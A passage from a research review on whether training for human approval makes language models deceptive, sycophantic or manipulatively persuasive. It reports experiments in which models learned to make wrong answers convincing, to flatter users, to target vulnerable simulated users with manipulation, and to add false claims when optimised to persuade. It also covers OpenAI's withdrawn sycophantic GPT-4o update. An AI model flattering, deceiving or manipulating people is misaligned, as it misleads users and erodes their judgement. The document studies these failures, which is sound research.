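Wen and colleagues responded in the first version of the critique (2025), which appeared in December. They described their trained models as "model organisms", meaning models built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. On this view, the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended, because they had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such.

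They also defended the setup as realistic. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, though the leading laboratories probably can. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article.

The argument about hurried people has some force, because raters who cannot check the text are the relevant case for the limits of human evaluation. But hiding the story completely is too extreme. Before training, Wen and colleagues' raters were right 57 to 59% of the time with three minutes and the full story, so their judgements were poor but still carried some information about which answers were correct. A reward model that could read the story might have learned from many such judgements to favour correct answers, at least weakly.

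The defence of shortening the policy's text is less convincing. Some companies may well train this way, but it changes what the experiment tests. The worry about RLHF is that a model may know more than the people who judge it and use that knowledge to please them. In the story task, the raters had the full text and the policy had about a tenth of it. The policy had little chance of being right, so its behaviour doesn't tell us whether a better-informed policy would choose persuasion over accuracy.

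The human measurements still stand, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study or find a fault in it. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. With the general reward, the policy learned to score well on a model of Chatbot Arena voters, and its arguments then convinced different people, who had the story in front of them and were paid to be right. Its tricks worked on people as well as on the reward model, although a policy could have found tricks that work only on a reward model, such as odd phrases that no person would find persuasive.

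Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot detect errors, even if nobody asks for deception. It does not show that RLHF usually does so, and the increases of 23 to 24 points on the story task are a poor guide to what a well-run pipeline would produce. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the policy received most problems in full and the critics doubt that the known flaws explain the result. Its main weakness is the handmade reward.

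### What a clean test would need

A clean test needs a policy that can find the right answer and raters who often can't tell whether it has. A policy that can't find the answer can earn more reward only by being more persuasive. If the raters can check everything, being right is usually the best way to earn approval, so the test doesn't involve the limits of human evaluation. People must also judge answers from both before and after training. The table shows how far each run met these conditions.

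| Training run | Could the policy find the answer? | Could the reward detect errors? | Did people judge the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, stories | Rarely | Only implausible arguments | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | It saw 65 to 70% of problems in full | Only failures on two easy tests | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, control | It improved with training | Yes, all of them | Yes |
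| Chandna and colleagues, corrected | Yes, from the full story | Yes, by checking the story | No |
| Chandna and colleagues, ablation | Rarely | Only implausible arguments | No |

The corrected run gave both the policy and the reward model the information they had lacked. It shows that RLHF can improve accuracy when the reward model can check the answer against the source. This is compatible with the theory's predictions for cases where the reward model cannot do so. Nobody has reported a run of the story task in which the policy reads the full story but the reward reflects the judgement of people who had no time to read it.

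Researchers could test whether raters' limited time makes wrong answers more convincing by collecting ratings under different time limits. One group might have three minutes per answer and another half an hour, and each group's ratings would train a separate reward model. Both reward models and both policies would receive the full story, so the raters' time would be the only difference. If wrong answers became more convincing after training on the hurried ratings but not after training on the careful ones, the raters' limited time would be the likely cause. A control run that rewards correct answers would show whether the policy can learn the task.

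New raters would then judge the answers under the same time limit, without knowing which model produced them. The researchers should calculate the false positive rate from questions that every model got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. They should also report the total number of wrong answers that raters accepted, because a more accurate model can mislead people less often even if its mistakes are more convincing.

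Such a test would need more questions than Wen and colleagues used. If each answer went to one rater, researchers would need about 390 wrong answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50% at the 5% significance level. A model with 72% accuracy would have to answer about 1,400 questions to make that many mistakes. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times. The significance tests in Wen and colleagues' study measure variation between raters, so they can't show whether a second run with the same settings would produce an equally persuasive model.

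Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

A brief search found no replication of Wen and colleagues' experiment with human raters, and no better-designed test of human error before and after RLHF. The nearest later experiment is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which examines four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

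These results fit the idea that training for approval can reward misleading language. But the experiment measured satisfaction and how the model wrote, not what readers believed. A reader may notice a weasel word and discount the claim, or rate a pleasant answer highly without believing all of it.

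## Do raters and users reward agreement over accuracy?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis and asks how to stop. One answer agrees and offers tips for breaking the habit. Another explains that the danger is a myth. A rater may prefer the first answer because they share the belief or cannot check it, which is a limit of evaluation. But a rater who knows the belief is false may also prefer that answer because it is friendlier and does what the user asked. In that case the problem is one of incentives, because the rater recognized the error.

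Raters may choose a pleasant but wrong answer because they don't know it is wrong or because they prefer it anyway. Either choice teaches a reward model sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A fact-checking tool helps raters who don't know the correct answer, but those who prefer the pleasant error need different instructions or a reason to care about accuracy. Researchers could separate the two causes by telling raters which answer is correct and letting them choose again.

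### What annotators' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the equation

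log-odds of preferring A = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight w measures how much that feature matters when all the others are equal.

The equation predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted on, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

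A six-point advantage, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to about 0.24 points of learned reward. That is small, but training at an optimisation strength of β = 5 would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by about 3.3.

The analysis does not separate users who are right from users who are wrong, and agreeing with a user who is right is helpful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tried to make this distinction. It used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to rate how agreeable each answer was from 0 to 6. The grader was applied to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture the values of people in different countries.

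| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures exclude comparisons in which both answers were equally agreeable.

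Some of this preference is legitimate. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena voters may have wanted users validated, or may have disagreed with the AI grader about who was in the wrong.

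Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. They add that even if raters rewarded agreement for good reasons, a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. The model could then also agree with users who are wrong. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with rewritten answers, people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, which also suggests that raters have little preference for agreement itself.

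### Corrections against convincing errors

Sharma, Tong and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive error. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. For each misconception, a language model wrote a correction with an explanation, as well as 4,096 answers agreeing with the misconception. A reward model selected the highest-scoring of these answers, and five crowdworkers compared it with the correction.

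Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no access to the internet, and they had no pride at stake because they hadn't stated the false beliefs themselves. Their mistakes on the harder questions therefore look more like trouble judging the answers than a wish to hear something pleasant. However, the crowdworkers weren't asked what they believed, so the experiment can't rule out that some knowingly chose the friendlier answer.

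The reward model used to train Claude 2 was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It usually scored an answer that corrected the user's misconception and explained why above one that agreed with the user, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. Some of that margin probably reflects a preference for fuller answers, since just saying "that is not true" is unhelpful even when it is correct.

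### When optimisation reduces sycophancy

Optimising for human approval does not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, in which they generated up to 32 answers per prompt from an earlier version of Claude and selected the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As N grew, the selected answers less often adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

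During reinforcement learning, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude 2 became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem and to adjust its feedback on an argument to suit the user's opinion of it. The two methods used different prompts and started from different models. These mixed results fit Shapira and colleagues' theorem that optimisation increases agreement only if agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers.

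Even where sycophancy fell, a better reward model would have reduced it further. The researchers made a less sycophantic reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Answers selected using the ordinary reward model were consistently more sycophantic than those selected using this one.

They also instructed a model to agree with the misconceptions, and used best-of-N to select one of 4,096 answers for each. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that Claude 2's reward model selected were still sycophantic. A perfect judge, which always prefers a truthful answer, would have selected a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time, when none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but a sycophantic one scored higher.

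### Sycophancy that does not come from ratings

Models show some sycophancy before anyone rates their answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished chatbots. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an opening sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

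The researchers distinguish how strongly a model favors its answer from how far a suggestion moves it. The lead is the log probability of the model's answer minus the log probability of the suggested answer. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong answer suggested by the user 30%. The right answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio, is 0.69, so the model changes its answer if the user's opinion reduces that lead by 1. A chatbot that gives the two answers 95% and 1% has a lead of about 4.6 and keeps its answer even if the lead falls by 3. Counting only changed answers would make the chatbot seem less sycophantic, although the user's opinion moved it three times as far.

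Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable stranger's. Models could easily learn this from pre-training text, where a statement is often a good clue to what comes next. Part of the effect comes from merely mentioning an option rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim.

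Models learned during post-training to give in to objections. When the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answer. Every post-trained model abandoned it more often than its base model. Even when they had been most certain, the finished chatbots gave up 6 to 52% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

Training on preferences is not the only possible reason models give in when users object. In one family of models, Tülu 3, the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation then reduced it. In another, OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Examples in which the assistant does whatever the user asks may teach a model to treat an objection as an instruction. Ratings could still contribute indirectly if those examples came from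 chatbots trained on ratings. Yao and colleagues say their study can't identify which part of the training is responsible.

A model's uncertainty also matters, but confidence protects it less than one might expect from Shapira and colleagues' theory. A model that is certain when the prompt contains only the question may become uncertain once the user disagrees.

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the sentence "I think the answer is X" changed 12 to 52% of post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. Several models changed their most confident answers almost as often as their least confident ones, but Qwen2.5 usually kept its high-confidence answers. These tests used short exchanges without reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

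AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for desirable traits, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of rules. Across 20 such traits, models trained with rules that promoted the trait agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rules that promoted its opposite. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen those traits because they seemed likely to cause it. Among 20 randomly chosen traits, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

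### Do people reward their own mistakes?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters judge the answers. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception usually believes it, so a sycophantic answer matches what they already think when they rate it. An independent rater may not share the misconception.

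Suppose 10% of people believe a myth, and believers choose an answer that agrees with the myth over a correction 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. If the believers who ask about the myth also rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If randomly chosen people rate them, it wins only 26%, so the reward model learns to favour the correction. But if 60% of people believe the myth, the agreeing answer wins 56% of the time even with randomly chosen raters. Having people other than the user rate answers therefore helps most when few people share the mistaken belief.

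Using independent raters also helps less if people like supportive answers in general. A rater who knows the user is wrong may still think that a gentle answer treats the user better. Whether Shapira and colleagues' conjecture holds depends on how much of the bias comes from raters preferring answers that match their own views.

They state the conjecture without testing it, and the closest evidence is inconclusive. Chatbot Arena visitors, who vote on answers to their own prompts, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement when the user made an invalid moral claim. Yet across all topics, when answers differed in agreeableness, they chose the more agreeable one about as often as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that each way of collecting ratings puts people in a different role, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

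A proper test would show the same two answers to prompt writers and to independent raters, some of whom share the writers' beliefs. If the raters who share those beliefs favoured agreement as much as the writers did, the shared beliefs would explain the bias. If the writers favoured it more, having written the prompt would add to the bias, perhaps because people dislike being corrected.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

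Chatbot users can rate responses to their own prompts with a thumbs-up button. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding these ratings to its training rewards in a new way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

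The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The clicks therefore probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI has not shown that they caused it on their own.

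A small change in weighting can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while a signal based on users' clicks scores it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the clicks have 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before users see it, generally looked good, but none of those required for a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and by which answers users prefer. If users approve of flattery, it therefore counts as an improvement in both the tests and the new reward signal.

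Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers may have had an advantage over ordinary users. A tester can try several business plans to see whether the model praises them all, but a user who is told that their plan is brilliant can't tell from that one conversation whether the model would praise any plan. Flattery can therefore be hidden from an individual user even though they can read the whole response.

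OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite users to try a model before launch.

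In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people come to regret following flattering advice. But if they never discover that the advice was bad, their long-term ratings will have the same flaw as their short-term feedback. Neither statement gives measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how much each change contributed.

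In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, which were played by other language models. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the manipulation or deception. Because the researchers designed the simulated users, the experiment does not measure how often real users reward manipulation.

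### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. In two experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read an AI-written reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

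On a seven-point scale, people who received sycophantic advice were 1.0 to 2.1 points more convinced that they were right and 0.5 to 1.3 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest, though still clear, in the conversations about real conflicts. They were about the same whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

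Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, by about 9% according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

Participants in the imagined disputes may have rated the sycophantic reply highly because they thought it was correct, so their ratings do not establish that people knowingly prefer flattery to the truth. They did not know the forum's verdict, and the reply persuaded many of them that they had behaved well. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reader could easily miss this omission, since there is no sign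 of it in the reply.

The ratings also provide some indirect evidence on the own-prompt conjecture. If people rewarded agreement much more when they had written the prompt themselves, we might expect a larger effect when they discussed their own conflicts. But rated quality rose by about 9% for both real and imagined conflicts. However, the people who rated replies to imagined conflicts judged them from the user's point of view, so they were not independent raters. They also read a single reply instead of having a conversation.

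Every participant received some AI advice, so the experiments cannot separate the harm done by sycophantic replies from the good done by non-sycophantic ones. They also measured only what people said they were willing to do, not whether anyone apologised.

People can recognise sycophancy in someone else's conversation when asked to look for it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants read conversations with an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one. They rated the sycophantic chatbot's flattery and agreement about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher on nine-point scales. A developer could therefore ask raters about flattery separately instead of relying on them to mark it down when they judge overall quality.

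### How sycophantic are current models?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The study also used 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature. The typical model clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action in only about 1,400 of them. Endorsements made up 47% of these clear verdicts, or roughly a tenth of all the statements.

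Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages they had written to elicit inappropriate agreement. Most of the messages were built around false or disputed claims. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, and several Claude models were close to zero. These figures don't estimate how often the models flatter ordinary users, because every message was a deliberate test.

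Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the users who most need it. In the human preference data, raters also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to other views.

Personal information about the user makes the problem worse. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile had little effect, so the increase did not come from the extra text alone. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

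The contrast between GPT-4o Mini and the much newer Claude 4.6 Opus does not show that sycophancy is falling, because the two models also differ in size and developer. The test leaves out the latest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and gives each model only one chance to respond. A model that rejects a false claim at first may still give in when the user objects, as most of the smaller chatbots in Yao and colleagues' study did.

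Studies are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticized existing research for not examining whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic.

Sycophancy ratings from people and from AI judges may not measure the same thing. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, five people rated 73 answers for both sycophancy and refusal to help. The correlation between refusal and lack of sycophancy was 0.71 in their ratings, but only 0.07 in the AI judge's ratings of the same answers. The five raters were the audit's author, three family members and one other person, so their ratings may not be typical. If other people judge the same way, a model could seem less sycophantic to them just by refusing more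 requests, while its score from an AI judge would hardly change.

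## What happens when a model is optimised to change people's minds?

A persuasive model changes what people believe, rather than winning their approval by agreeing with them as a sycophantic model does. Researchers can measure a change of belief without checking whether it was justified. If they then select a model's replies for how much they change beliefs, truth affects the reward only when people notice a falsehood and resist it. Ordinary raters are at least supposed to judge quality, so persuasion experiments are a more extreme case of rewarding falsehoods that people fail to detect.

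### A reward model for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

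The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o. From the conversation so far, it predicted how far the participant's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted shift. This is best-of-N with a learned reward for belief change instead of approval. The optimisation is fairly mild, since picking the best of 12 can make a reply at most 12 times as probable as before.

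For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They tested both methods on two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. In a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. All the messages in the sample came from the older of two GPT-4o versions in the study, so the scores may be less reliable for other models.

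The table gives the effects on persuasion and on the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

| What changed | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selected each Llama reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama imitated persuasive conversations | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 replaced that of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Larger Llama had instructions to fabricate information | −0.73 (may be chance) | −2.51 |

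The first row is the clearest evidence of what happens when replies are selected for changing beliefs, because the researchers changed only how each reply was chosen. The Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points without the reward model, and adding it made them almost a third more persuasive. It also made them slightly less accurate, a drop that was unlikely to be due to chance. With the reward model, the smaller Llama was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

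The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model with less to choose from.

Reinforcement learning can optimise a model further than picking from 12 replies can. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for persuasion alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward favoured whatever changed beliefs most, whether the method was fair or unfair. Some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination, meaning false statements produced without any aim to deceive.

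The drop in accuracy for GPT-4o is much larger, but its cause is unclear. The two versions are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, but OpenAI has not described that training in enough detail for outsiders to tell what it rewarded. The newer version dates from 27 March 2025, so it is not the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew that April. It was more persuasive and less accurate than the older version, but OpenAI may not have trained it to persuade.

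A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among open models given the same basic chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training Llama models to imitate example conversations improved their accuracy without making them less persuasive, perhaps because many of the examples came from GPT-4o, which had received far more extensive post-training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* also found that training could improve both persuasion and alignment when it combined guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account. A reward for persuasion alone does not favour methods of persuasion that are also accurate or aligned.

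### Persuasion by volume

The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

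The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with other instructions. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, so a participant read roughly nine or more false claims in a conversation instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, by 10 percentage points in one experiment and 14 in another.

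The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across their experimental conditions, but it explains less of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' arguments. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the models gained. This calculation is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions, not replies. Still, the reward model probably also selected for something else, such as better-chosen claims or a more convincing tone.

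### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The evidence suggests that falsehoods are not especially persuasive. If they were, a reward for changing minds would push a model towards lying. In one condition, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all their conditions, they also found no sign that a greater number of inaccurate claims was associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. They therefore think inaccuracy is more likely to be a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

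The fabrication test is weak on its own because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At 20 claims per conversation, that is one extra inaccurate claim in every two conversations. Even if inaccurate claims were much more persuasive than accurate ones, so few of them would hardly change the average persuasive effect. The comparison across all conditions is better evidence because accuracy varied much more, but the conditions also differed in other ways.

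Inaccuracy can do harm even if it is only a by-product of persuasion. If false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, adding claims increases a model's reward whether or not the facts support them, and the reward does nothing to remove the false ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues selected the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

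Participants in a later set of experiments rarely seemed to notice when claims were false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people after each conversation whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People's sense that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In terms of Xing's model, the attention multiplier for the truth of these claims was close to 0.

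### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were given instructions but no special training in persuasion. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten UK policies, while the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

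All the human persuaders except the randomly recruited laypeople could win prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople had performed best in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that everyone would discuss and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

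| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters in the second experiment had two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their earlier conversations had changed people's minds, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, a rise that may be due to chance.

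The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to wait about as long and write about as little as the debaters, it lost its lead. The measured difference in persuasiveness between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

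This supports the explanation that AI persuades through the volume of information, but the researchers changed speed and length together. People who get shorter messages at a slower pace also have more chance to think of objections, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims or because participants had time to examine them. The difference matters for raters because extra time would help them only in the second case.

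The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The stakes were low, but a donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey answer.

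When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A rating given straight after a conversation would reflect the effect on opinions before most of it faded.

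### Arguments for right and wrong quiz answers

A quiz can show whether persuasion made people more mistaken, which the experiments on opinions cannot, because most political positions have no agreed correct answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants answer ten two-option questions while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

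| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None (people answered alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and harmed them more when it argued for the wrong one. It raised their scores by 12.2 points in the first case and lowered them by 15.1 in the second, so an AI that always argued this well would have to be right more than about 55% of the time to leave these quiz takers better off. A model that is usually right would therefore help on average, but it would still mislead people on the questions it gets wrong.

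In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 reduced people's accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers. People followed its wrong suggestions more often than they followed wrong suggestions from the human persuaders in the first experiment, but there was no clear difference for correct suggestions.

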